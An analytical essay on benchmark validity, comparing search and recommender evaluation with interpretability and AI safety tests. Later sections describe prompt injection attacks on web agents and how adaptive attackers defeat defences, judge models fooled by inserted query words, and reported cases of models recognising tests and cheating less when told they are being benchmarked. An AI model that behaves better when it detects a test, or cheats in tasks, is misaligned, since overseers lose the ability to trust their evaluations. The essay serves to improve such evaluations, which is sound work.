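Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order gives its nDCG, a score between 0 and 1. If a system returns passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, its DCG is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order, 3, 2, 0, has a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26, so the system's nDCG is 4 / 4.26, or about 0.94.

Parry and colleagues also used nDCG to estimate how well a system could reasonably do. They ranked the passages by the new annotators' average grade, as if the annotators were a search system. This ranking scored 0.81 against the original judgments. The best search systems, which use large language models or learned from them, already score 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting the original assessors' opinions better than other people can, and Parry and colleagues suspect it would be overfitted to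 those opinions.

The ceiling is approximate, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, and the average of ten annotators might match the original assessors better than the average of two. But the study's second result supports the same worry, because systems based on large language models moved most in the ranking when the judgments changed. One that used GPT-4o to reorder BM25's results fell significantly, while a smaller model called RankZephyr often rose. A high tau for the whole list can therefore hide changes near the top, where researchers usually want to know which system is best.

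### A weaker requirement than true labels

Search benchmarks have worked without true labels because their users wanted only to compare systems. In her talk *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees says that absolute scores are not meaningful and argues that differences between assessors matter only if they change how systems compare. A benchmark can therefore do without correct labels if its labels are defensible and its ranking of methods stays roughly the same when one defensible set replaces another.

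Defensible labels are easier to identify in search than in interpretability because anyone who might have typed a query can reasonably judge what answers it. Whether a model uses a certain feature is not a matter of opinion in this way, so asking a second expert would not settle it. Interpretability researchers can still vary the choices they consider arbitrary, such as an evaluation's random seed or the number of features it includes. If the best method changes with such a choice, the benchmark fails the requirement, regardless of which features the model actually uses.

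### Repeating the same evaluation

Chanin made such checks on SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. He examined six of its evaluations, and these five are enough to show the range of results:

- *Sae-probes* measures how well a few SAE features can classify texts. It uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.
- *RAVEL* is the causal-editing test, which scores attempts to change one fact about a city and leave its other facts alone.
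- *Automated description* is the interpretability score in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature is active.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. Researchers switch off the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
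- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one probe for each of several professions. Researchers switch off the features that matter most to one probe and measure how much more this harms that probe than the others.

He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE and changed only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores must come from the evaluation itself.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
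|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies when a researcher runs the evaluation once on each of two SAEs. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s known exactly, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × s√2 to count as significant at the usual 5% level. But Chanin estimated s from only five runs, and the correct multiplier for such a small sample is 2.78:

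smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose a new SAE scores 0.05 higher than an old one. On TPP with 50 features, the threshold is 0.083, and two runs on the same SAE could easily differ by 0.05. On sae-probes, 0.05 is about six times the threshold of 0.008. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported improvement of 0.05 unless the paper also says how noisy the evaluation is.

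Researchers can reduce this noise by running the evaluation several times. With five runs for each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 1.46 s, or 0.031 on TPP, which the difference of 0.05 would exceed. He warns that the noise varies between SAEs by up to a factor of about two, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for other models.

Sae-probes is reliable partly because it uses 113 datasets. SAEBench's original version of the test uses only five. When a probe may use just one feature, the threshold is 0.035 for SAEBench's version and 0.004 for sae-probes. TREC also averages over about 50 queries to make its results more reliable.

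### Comparing SAEs that differ only a little

Training the same SAE design twice produces two different SAEs, so an evaluation that scores each SAE consistently may still not help in choosing between designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and tested them at ten points during training. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. Only seven of the 34 scores differed between variants clearly enough to rule out chance. Four of the seven only measure how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations, and the other three are RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes.

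On nine of the scores, a different variant won in each of the three training rounds. If all four variants were equally good, this would happen by chance three times in eight. A team that trained each variant once and compared them on one of these scores would have picked its winner more or less at random.

SAEs' scores on SCR and TPP also fell as training went on when the tests switched off 500 features. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse. On SCR, the scores of two of the four SAEs fell even at the standard setting of 10 features. Chanin rejects the explanation that longer training really does harm the quality these tests measure, for instance by splitting a concept over more features. His results on artificial data, where he knew the true features, support him in the case of SCR.

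He also checked whether the evaluations ranked SAEs similarly, using Spearman's correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from -1 to 1. For four SAEs he had deliberately made very different, the average correlation between evaluations was 0.44. For the four similar variants, it was 0.08, so knowing which variant scored best on one evaluation was almost no help in predicting which would score best on another.

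The 0.08 isn't directly comparable with the values around 0.9 from search. Those came from different judges using the same score, while Chanin compared different scores, which may measure different qualities. An SAE could be good for classifying texts but bad for editing facts. However, this doesn't explain disagreement between two settings of the same test. When SAEBench's original probing test ranked the similar SAEs once with one feature and once with ten, the correlation between the two rankings was -0.4, so SAEs that did well with one setting tended to do worse with the other. Nobody has argued that either setting is the correct one.

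SAEBench therefore only partly meets the weaker requirement. Its best evaluations can distinguish very different SAEs, but most can't reliably rank similar ones, and most papers on SAE design propose small changes. Search has a milder form of this problem, since rankings of nearly equal systems are also the most likely to change when the judge changes. But search researchers can usually rely on a large set of queries and a score with a clear meaning.

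### Stable rankings of the wrong thing

Ranking stability doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful. A search benchmark that scored systems by the average length of the documents they return would be worthless, even though it would give the same ranking every time. Chanin makes the same point about SAEs, noting that any fixed formula is repeatable, however arbitrary it is.

In one of his experiments, he shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so that each feature was still active on the same texts but had another feature's direction. Anyone who used these directions to edit or steer the model would get nonsense. The scores on sae-probes and automated description did not change, but RAVEL's score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to almost zero.

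This result is expected, because sae-probes and automated description depend only on when a feature is active. As a result, the evaluation Chanin found most reliable overall can't detect an SAE whose directions are all wrong, while two that he advises researchers to avoid can. The study with frozen SAEs supports a similar conclusion about random directions. A benchmark needs some evidence, apart from its own stability, that it measures what its users care about.

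Search researchers had evidence that gains on test collections carry over to real searches, though little of it was systematic. Voorhees mentions numerous techniques first developed on test collections that later improved search systems in ordinary use. Interpretability has few comparable cases, so researchers have looked for situations where they can know the right answer.

#### Artificial data

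Chanin also used an artificial model with 16,384 known features. Some could be active only when a broader feature was, as "poodle" might depend on "dog". He trained 35 SAEs on the model's activations, with five designs and seven levels of sparsity. He matched the SAEs' directions with those of the known features and checked whether SAEs with better matches also scored higher on the benchmark's tests.

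Probing did fairly well, with a correlation above 0.8 with true quality on tasks that combined several features when the probe used 16 SAE features. TPP's correlation was close to zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 when the test switched off 10 features but -0.64 when it switched off 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower with 500 switched off. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs even at the standard setting.

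Probing also had a limit, because tasks about a single feature were too easy to separate good SAEs from very good ones. Nearly every SAE classified more than 99% of the cases correctly, although the average cosine similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

As with explained variance, a test's failure on artificial data is more convincing than its success. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active, SCR's correlation with the true quality ranged from 0.90 to -0.10. A researcher who had tried only the most favourable version would have recommended SCR. RAVEL and automated description need real text and a real language model, so he could not check them this way.

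#### Planted behaviours and predicted interventions

Pando and AuditBench plant behaviours in real language models to provide a correct answer. That answer is only as reliable as the training that planted the behaviour. The ranking of tools may also depend on the planting method, and a benchmark's ranking shouldn't change with such an arbitrary choice.

A third approach is to use an explanation to predict what will happen when someone changes the model or its input, then make the change and compare the prediction with the model's output. This test doesn't depend on an assessor's judgment, and researchers can also run it on behaviours that nobody planted in the model.

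RAVEL works this way, and it did better in Chanin's audit than its modest reputation might suggest. Its main score had little noise, fell sharply when he shuffled the decoder, and was among the few that could be used to distinguish similar SAEs. These results are a good reason to build more tests of this kind. For now, SAEBench's version works with only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, because its lists of cities and other items were made for that model.

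Correct predictions still don't prove that an explanation is right. Two different accounts of a model's computation can predict the same result for every change a researcher tries, yet disagree about one that nobody has tried. The researcher also has to decide which changes to test. Search researchers, though, compare methods using evidence that is about as limited. A relevance judgment gives only partial evidence about whether a system serves its users, and they made progress by collecting many judgments and checking that the rankings of systems were stable.

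### Language models as judges

Both fields now use language models for work that people used to do. In search, models label documents as relevant or not, which is far cheaper than paying assessors. In interpretability, models describe features, rate steered answers and decide whether an investigator has found a planted behaviour.

These judges look good by the standard of ranking stability. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of labels from an open challenge in which eight teams had language models judge passages from TREC 2023. Many of the sets produced similar rankings of search systems, even though some were much more generous than others. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) found a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 between rankings from a model's judgments and from reference judgments. It treats the two as equivalent because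 Voorhees had found that rankings from different human assessors usually agree with a tau above 0.9.

That standard is too lenient when it covers a whole list of systems, because almost any judge can tell a strong system from a very weak one. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an experiment in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. At that level, rankings based on the model's judgments and on human judgments would order about 47 of the 190 pairs of systems differently. Two people would probably also disagree more about the best systems than about the whole list, so model error probably doesn't explain the entire drop.

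#### Inflated labels

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared four small open models with TREC's assessors. On judgments of whether a passage was relevant or not, the models overrated relevance in 19 to 45% of cases and underrated it in 2 to 11%. Their confidence was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

The models did better when they had to choose the more relevant of two passages, but only when swapping the order of the passages didn't change their choice. It did in 24 to 45% of cases. In the rest, their choices matched the assessors' judgments 85 to 93% of the time.

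Generosity alone does little harm to a ranking, because raising every system's score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Not all model judges are generous, either. Saha and colleagues asked models to mark the useful parts of Wikipedia articles and to judge whole articles, and found that some larger and newer models were too strict. Both generous and strict models had trouble when only a short passage in a long article was relevant.

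#### Judges that respond to query words

A more serious problem is that some models rate documents as more relevant just because they contain the query's words. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query into each. With a short, basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. Other prompts reduced the errors, and the newer GPT-4o made far fewer.

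GPT-4 with the basic prompt had agreed with human assessors about as well as people agree with each other. The usual check had missed the fault because ordinary test collections contain no random passages. The models and prompts in the study that agreed better with people were generally harder to fool, but there were clear exceptions.

Yu and colleagues separated the effect of words from the effect of meaning. They added one of three sentences to passages irrelevant to the query "do goldfish grow". The first answered the question without using the words "goldfish" or "grow", the second contained both words but was not about fish, and the third was the query itself. Most of the models gave passages containing the answer only middling grades. Adding the query led Gemma to rate most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, though two of the four models were mostly unaffected.

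Such a bias affects some search systems more than others. BM25 ranks documents by the query words they contain, so it should gain more from a judge biased toward those words than a neural system that also finds paraphrases. Adding more queries can't correct this error, because BM25 and the judge share the same preference. The models in both experiments were either small or from 2024 or earlier, and today's best models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Repeating the experiments with newer models would be an easy way to check.

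#### Judges that resemble the system

Rahmani and colleagues use the word *circularity* for cases in which the same language model ranks documents and then judges the ranking. If the model overrates a document, it ranks the document too high, and the same error then inflates the ranking's score. They describe an experiment in which Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz created a search run using the same procedure that had produced the automatic judgments for a task at TREC 2024. The run scored consistently better with those judgments than with human ones.

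Few researchers would do this deliberately, but a milder version could easily arise by accident because many search systems now use large language models or learn from their output. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier study found no general tendency for language models to favour text written by language models, even those of the same family, which is some evidence against a broader form of the worry. However, the study did not test for circularity, which depends on what ranked the documents rather than what wrote them.

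How much of this applies to interpretability depends on the language model's task. In automated description, the model predicts whether a feature is active on a text, and researchers can check the prediction against the feature's recorded activation. A model that always predicted "active" would be wrong on every text where the feature is inactive, so inflating its judgments would give it no advantage. Circularity is still possible, because the model that writes a description and the one that reads it may both interpret it in a way that a person would not.

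Ratings of steered answers, like those in AxBench, are more vulnerable to judge errors because the judge model's rating is itself the label, with no ground truth to check it against. A judge that overrates passages containing the query words might also overrate answers that keep naming the concept without saying anything about it. AxBench's separate ratings for fluency and for following the request give some protection. Researchers could test for this bias directly by adapting Alaofi and colleagues' method and having the judge rate random words with the concept's name inserted.

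## Fixed test sets and opponents that adapt

A test collection is a *static test*, because its makers fix the items before they know which system it will test. In an *adaptive test*, the tester chooses items in response to the system. A static test is usually enough for news search, because neither the articles nor the queries respond to the system. In AI safety, however, attackers can adapt to a defence, models can recognise that they are being tested, and published test items can end up in training data.

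### Why a collection from 1999 still works

Voorhees and colleagues added judgments to TREC-8 for documents that newer neural systems had found, and the rankings of systems hardly changed (Kendall's tau was above 0.99). The neural systems found some new relevant documents, but none found more than 23 across 50 queries, or about one for every two queries.

The original pools were deep and varied, and people had steered some of the searches by hand. To find out how much those people had contributed, the researchers removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only human-steered runs had found. They then added results from the neural systems and other automatic runs to the pools, which recovered fewer than 100 of the missing documents. The collection had lost about a fifth of its known relevant documents, yet tau was still 0.98. Most automatic systems had never ranked the lost documents highly,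 so removing them had little effect on those systems' scores. The three neural systems moved somewhat, and one of them had found 50 of the documents. The human searchers' work therefore mattered more for evaluating the neural systems than the older ones.

Shallower pools are less reliable. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues, 2020) used data from a 2019 TREC task in which assessors had judged only the top ten results of each run. The study simulated collections with pools from about half of the traditional systems, then used those collections to rank the neural systems. The tau correlation with the official ranking was 0.68 for documents and 0.57 for passages. When the pools came from half of the neural systems instead, it was 0.84 for documents and 0.87 for passages.

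The traditional pools also drew on fewer runs, since only 11 traditional systems took part, compared with 26 or 27 neural ones. These pools were worse even at ranking other traditional systems, so the number of runs probably explains part of the difference. Either way, a fixed collection needs a wide search for relevant documents at the start, and that work stays useful because the documents don't change.

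### Attackers who respond to a defence

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and other material written by strangers. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in that material to make the agent act against its user's interests. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. If they wrote the attempts before the defence existed, a low rate may mean only that the defence blocks those particular attempts.

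*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of seven existing defences with the most successful adaptive one. The tests use AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking and booking travel. On one small open model, the average attack success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive rate was 11.5 points higher than the static rate. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had low static rates.

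The true gap may be smaller. He and colleagues measured static rates on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If they chose cases that were easier to attack, part of the increase comes from that choice. A rate of 50% on 40 cases also has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The researchers were also proposing their own defence, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, so they had some interest in showing that older defences fail.

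In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried each of eight defences against three automated attack methods. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the results. They prepared fixed attacks against the undefended model, then adaptive attacks against each defence, and tested both kinds on held-out examples. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations.

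In the other eight, the fixed attack succeeded more often. Shi and colleagues suspect that the automated search got poor feedback from the defended model and became stuck, even though successful attacks existed. An adaptive test can therefore also make a defence look safer than it is, so testers should run both kinds of test and use the higher attack success rate.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because its adaptive attacks started from the same pages as its static ones. The researchers built 180 pages with deceptive pop-ups for each of two kinds of web agent. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker had up to ten attempts to revise each page for each defence, and they then ran the chosen page three more times. The table shows the share of runs in which the attacker succeeded.

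| Defence | Agent that also reads page elements, fixed | Same agent, adaptive | Agent that sees only screenshots, fixed | Same agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | not tested | 92.0 | not tested |
| SnapGuard, which checks screenshots | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD, which shows the agent examples of caution | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
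| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |

A researcher who tested only on the fixed pages would have chosen SnapGuard, but it lost most of its advantage once the attacker could respond. Its alarms on the fixed pages had come mostly from a general visual feature of the pages, not from anything deceptive in them.

Many of the other defences had already failed on the fixed pages. Several defences in the study cut attack success to nearly 0% on an older benchmark, whose pop-ups openly stated their harmful purpose. For those that failed on the new pages, a different fixed test was enough to expose the weakness, and the attacks did not need to adapt. Low attack success on the older benchmark seems to have shown mainly that a defence could recognise that benchmark's style of attack.

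He, Zhang and their colleagues used small open models, and leading companies' models may be more resistant. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. That is encouraging, but how well the result holds against attackers who study the model depends on how much the testers adapted their attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

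BM25 ranks documents the same way whether or not it is being evaluated, but a language model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may misbehave because the test appears to have no real consequences. In either case, its score on a static test is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models the transcripts of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked up to five questions about where each had come from. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

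The exact scores depend on which real conversations the researchers used. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted. They recommend that developers report recognition scores alongside safety benchmark results.

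Developers' reports suggest that models often think about being tested. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Its report on Mythos 5 adds that models don't always put this awareness into words, so reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect it.

Anthropic therefore also uses white-box tools. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. In the randomNum study, however, such tools seldom detected that one thing had caused another. The rise is informative if the method stayed the same, but the 43% is a rough estimate at best.

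The post's main criticism is that Anthropic doesn't report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This affects how to interpret an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 audit conversations, or 1%. If it recognised the test in 430 of them and behaved well for that reason, all 10 failures came from the other 570, a rate of 1.8%. That correction is modest, but it assumes the model recognises tests at random. If it mostly recognises the conversations in which it would otherwise misbehave, the true rate could be far higher, and we can't tell how much higher from the audit alone.

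*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic report, describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities.

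Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The result comes from one environment, and the author calls it tentative. The sentence might also have reduced cheating by reminding the model to behave well, rather than by telling it about the test. A comparison with a reminder that doesn't mention a test would help to separate these explanations.

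If the effect is real, a lower cheating rate on a benchmark could mean that a model cheats less or that it recognises the benchmark more often. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on the author's whole benchmark, against about 30% for the next best model. Those two rates don't show how much of the difference would remain in ordinary use.

### Test items in the training data

A benchmark can also lose its value once its items are public, even if no opponent adapts to it and the model does not detect the test. The items can end up in the data that developers use to train a model or a defence. The score on the fixed test then improves, but the system may have learned to handle only those items.

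Zhang and colleagues show that a perfect score on a fixed test set can be misleading. They trained the WARD-2B detector further on their benchmark's attack pages, and the attack success rate on those pages fell from about 90% to zero. When they replaced the deceptive text with harmless notices, the original detector raised false alarms on 1.1% of the pages, while the retrained one did so on 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. On harmless pop-ups from the older benchmark, false alarms rose from zero to more than 40%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers trained it on the test pages deliberately, but accidental training on test items could produce the same perfect score, and fewer people would think to check for false alarms.

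For large language models, outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as their knowledge cutoff and lists public information from the internet among their training data. Any benchmark published before then could be in that data unless Anthropic filtered it out. An agent with web access may also find the answers during the test. The card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very difficult questions, presumably to keep the models from opening pages that contain the answers.

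Search and recommender research has the same weakness, as in the study of intent-aware recommenders that had trained on test data for most users. This problem needs the least new thinking of those discussed here, because researchers can still take the usual precautions of keeping some test items private and periodically replacing the public ones. However, private items don't stop attackers from adapting, because an attacker works on the deployed system and never needs to see the test. They also don't stop a model from recognising a test by its style.

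### What search did about spam

Web pages change in response to search engines, so the contrast between static documents and adaptive opponents is too simple for web search. Website owners profit from a high rank, and search-engine optimisation is the business of getting one. Much of it is harmless, but web spammers fill pages with popular query words. When search engines began to rely on links as well as words, spammers began to create networks of pages that link to each other.

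Spammers don't respond to a test collection. Researchers copy part of the web at one moment and test new systems on that copy. Its spam was aimed at the big search engines of the day, not at the system being tested. A new ranking formula could do well on the copy and then fail within months if a major search engine adopted it, because spammers would start to work against it. The same gap exists between static and adaptive tests of AI defences.

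TREC's spam track, which ran from 2005 to 2007, dealt with part of the problem. It gave email filters messages in the order people had received them. A filter had to classify each message before receiving the correct answer, which it could then use to improve. In some later versions, the answers came late or for only some messages. Because the spam changed over time, the track measured how well filters kept up with change, which ordinary test collections don't do.

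The track also scored filters on both the spam they let through and the good mail they blocked, so a filter couldn't win by blocking everything. The organisers ran filters on private mail as well as public collections, which kept part of the test out of developers' hands. AI safety benchmarks could use all of these ideas. For example, a developer could replay attacks on a model in the order people discovered them and see whether a defence trained on the earlier attacks stops the later ones.

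Even so, the spammers in the recordings had adapted to older filters and could not react to the one under test. This gap was tolerable for email, because a filter that misses a new kind of spam only lets through some unwanted messages, and users' complaints help to correct it. But an attack that gets an agent to send out private files does its damage the first time, and users may not complain because they may not notice. Tests of AI defences therefore need an opponent who can respond to the defence before it goes into use.

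### What a baseline means for a defence

A defence should first be compared with the same system without it. In Zhang and colleagues' static test of the agent that also reads page elements, three detectors raised no alarms, so attacks succeeded 89% of the time, the same as with no defence. Three sets of written warnings left the attack success rate the same or slightly higher. A reader who saw only the 89% for a detector might have thought that it stopped about one attack in ten.

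Researchers should also test a simple defence, since it might do as well as a complicated one. In Shi and colleagues' static test, a plain warning at the end of the prompt stopped far more attacks than three other changes to the prompt, including adding worked examples and rewriting the suspicious text. But warnings had no effect in Zhang and colleagues' test. As with BM25, how well a simple method works depends on the task, so researchers have to test it each time.

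An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. He and colleagues therefore also measure how often an agent completes its user's task, both with and without an attack. DeAction gave some protection in the web tests, but its score against attacks means little without its false alarm rate. With one kind of agent, it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

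Testers must also put a minimum of effort into an adaptive test. A half-hearted attack makes a new defence look stronger, much as an untuned baseline makes a new search method look better, and researchers have a similar incentive to accept either one.

Shi and colleagues report how many times each attack method queried the model, which lets readers judge the effort. They could build a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. If a defended system survives a $10 attack, the defence has had some effect, but a real attacker could easily spend more. Shi and colleagues don't think training alone can fully solve the problem, and they expect most defences to make attacks harder and more expensive rather than impossible. Plotting attack success against effort would show this better than a single success rate.

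### The cost of adaptive tests

Search researchers can compare results across papers when everyone uses the same queries, documents and judgments. Results from an adaptive test are less comparable by design, because each defence faces different attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound for similar reasons. It likens them to a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

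The number of attempts is an obvious example. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.05, this gives 5% for one attempt and 40% for ten, so two papers could report these different rates for the same system.

Converting both rates to one attempt doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of 100 harmful requests has a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt on System A, while on System B ten of the requests always succeed and the other 90 never do. Both systems have a 10% success rate with one attempt, but with 20 attempts per request, A's rate rises to 88% and B's stays at 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found such differences in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. A setting that makes a model's answers more random hardly changed the average one-attempt success rate over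 most of its range, but it greatly changed how the chances of success varied between prompts.

They set two conditions for a sound comparison of attack success rates. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, which requires the same kinds of harmful goal and the same limits on the attacker. The measurements also have to be valid, which depends heavily on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Adaptive tests can meet both conditions if researchers hold the goals, the limits and the judge constant and let only the attacks vary. The tester's skill is harder to hold constant. Zhang and colleagues gave their automated attacker separate instructions for each defence, so a defence's score may partly depend on how good those instructions were.

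Static tests are still useful, partly because they take few resources to run. A defence that fails one is weak, and developers can rerun the same items after every change to see whether something has broken. But passing one is not evidence that a defence is strong. He and colleagues' adaptive test has 40 cases. With a fixed set, researchers can test ten times as many, but they learn less about an attacker who responds.

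As a compromise, researchers could pool the successful attacks that testers find against each defence and run all of them against every defence. This would restore a shared test, though the attack success rate against each defence would be a low estimate of its weakness. Pooling could work reasonably well, because attacks often carry over from one system to another. When Zhang and colleagues reused their adapted pages on two other models without further search, the attacks succeeded in 84 to 95% of runs on average. Later search systems found few relevant documents that the TREC-8 pool had missed, but nobody has shown that later attackers would find few new attacks.

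## Tests on live users and evaluations inside AI companies

Recommender companies can check their scores on logged data against what real users do by running A/B tests, which give each user one of two versions of the system at random. The two groups are therefore alike on average in age, taste and everything else that might affect the result, so any difference between their results comes from the versions or from chance. The usual measure is the *click-through rate*, the share of recommendations that users click.

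Safety researchers need a similar check on whether models that do well on safety benchmarks also cause less harm in ordinary use. But few people outside AI companies can observe that use, and testing a harm on users is much harder to justify than testing a recommendation.

### Where logged data and live tests disagree

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, found that recommending the most popular stories, a standard baseline, performed best on logged data and worst with live readers of the Swiss news site. Recommenders that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate by up to 35%, and visits became 2.5 times as long.

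Readers probably find the popular stories without help. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out that a perfect predictor of behaviour would recommend the items users would have chosen on their own. Such a system would score perfectly on logged data but be of little use. This complicates the advice to try simple baselines. On the Epinions data, a list of popular items predicted logged behaviour better than a neural recommender did, but that doesn't show users would have preferred the list.

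Scores on logged data can also predict clicks poorly outside the news site. *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) reports live tests on five commercial services, including a pet shop and a video-streaming site. Each service tried five versions of a nearest-neighbour recommender for 18 days. The version with the best score on logged data got the most clicks only 12.86% of the time, worse than the 20% expected from picking at random. With a different score, which gave less credit for popular items and used only a user's earlier actions to predict later ones, the top-scoring version got the most clicks 34.29% of the time.

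Both percentages are less certain than they look. They match 9 and 24 successes out of 70 cases, but those cases seem to be 14 recommendation-list lengths tested on the same five services. The researchers also chose the better score from 42 candidates when they already had the live results, so it might do worse on a new service.

*Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (Peska, 2020) compared 800 recommender variants on logged data from a Czech travel agency, then tested 12 of them on the live site for a month. The variants that did best and worst on the live site had almost the same scores on logged data. The table shows their results for users who had looked at one to five tours. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the first relevant item is nearer the top.

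| | nDCG, first 100 results | Mean reciprocal rank | Top ten items new to the user | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best variant live | 0.21 | 0.15 | 80% | 1.12% |
| Worst variant live | 0.21 | 0.14 | 96% | 0.56% |

Peska suspects that the worse variant showed too few tours that users already knew, since people may trust a list more if they recognise part of it. This is only a guess, because the two variants also weighted a user's history differently. For new users, ranking scores on logged data tended to rise with the live results, but for users who had looked at 16 or more tours the relationship reversed. The test produced only 928 clicks, or about 77 per variant, so small differences between variants mean little.

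There is also some evidence that systems perform similarly on logged data and with live users. Peska describes a 2017 contest on job recommendations in which teams first developed their systems on logged data. The organisers invited some of the teams to continue with live users, and most of those did about as well as they had on the logged data.

### What simulated users add

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 recommenders on simulated users in six artificial environments, because a real site can't hold its users' tastes constant to find out why offline and online tests disagree. In one environment, users came to like a topic more each time they received an item about it, but got bored if they received too many in a short time.

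In all six environments, recommenders with better scores on logged data tended to get higher ratings from the simulated users, but past a certain point, further improvements on logged data raised ratings very little. Users may therefore never notice a small but significant improvement over a well-tuned baseline.

The simulation also produced an effect that researchers could not have predicted from any log. When tastes could change, a recommender that gave everyone the most popular items scored almost the same on logged data as random recommendations, but its users gave much higher ratings. It kept recommending the same topics until users liked them. Average liking for each topic started at about 3 out of 5 and ended above 4.5 for two topics. When the researchers kept tastes fixed, the popular items did no better than random ones.

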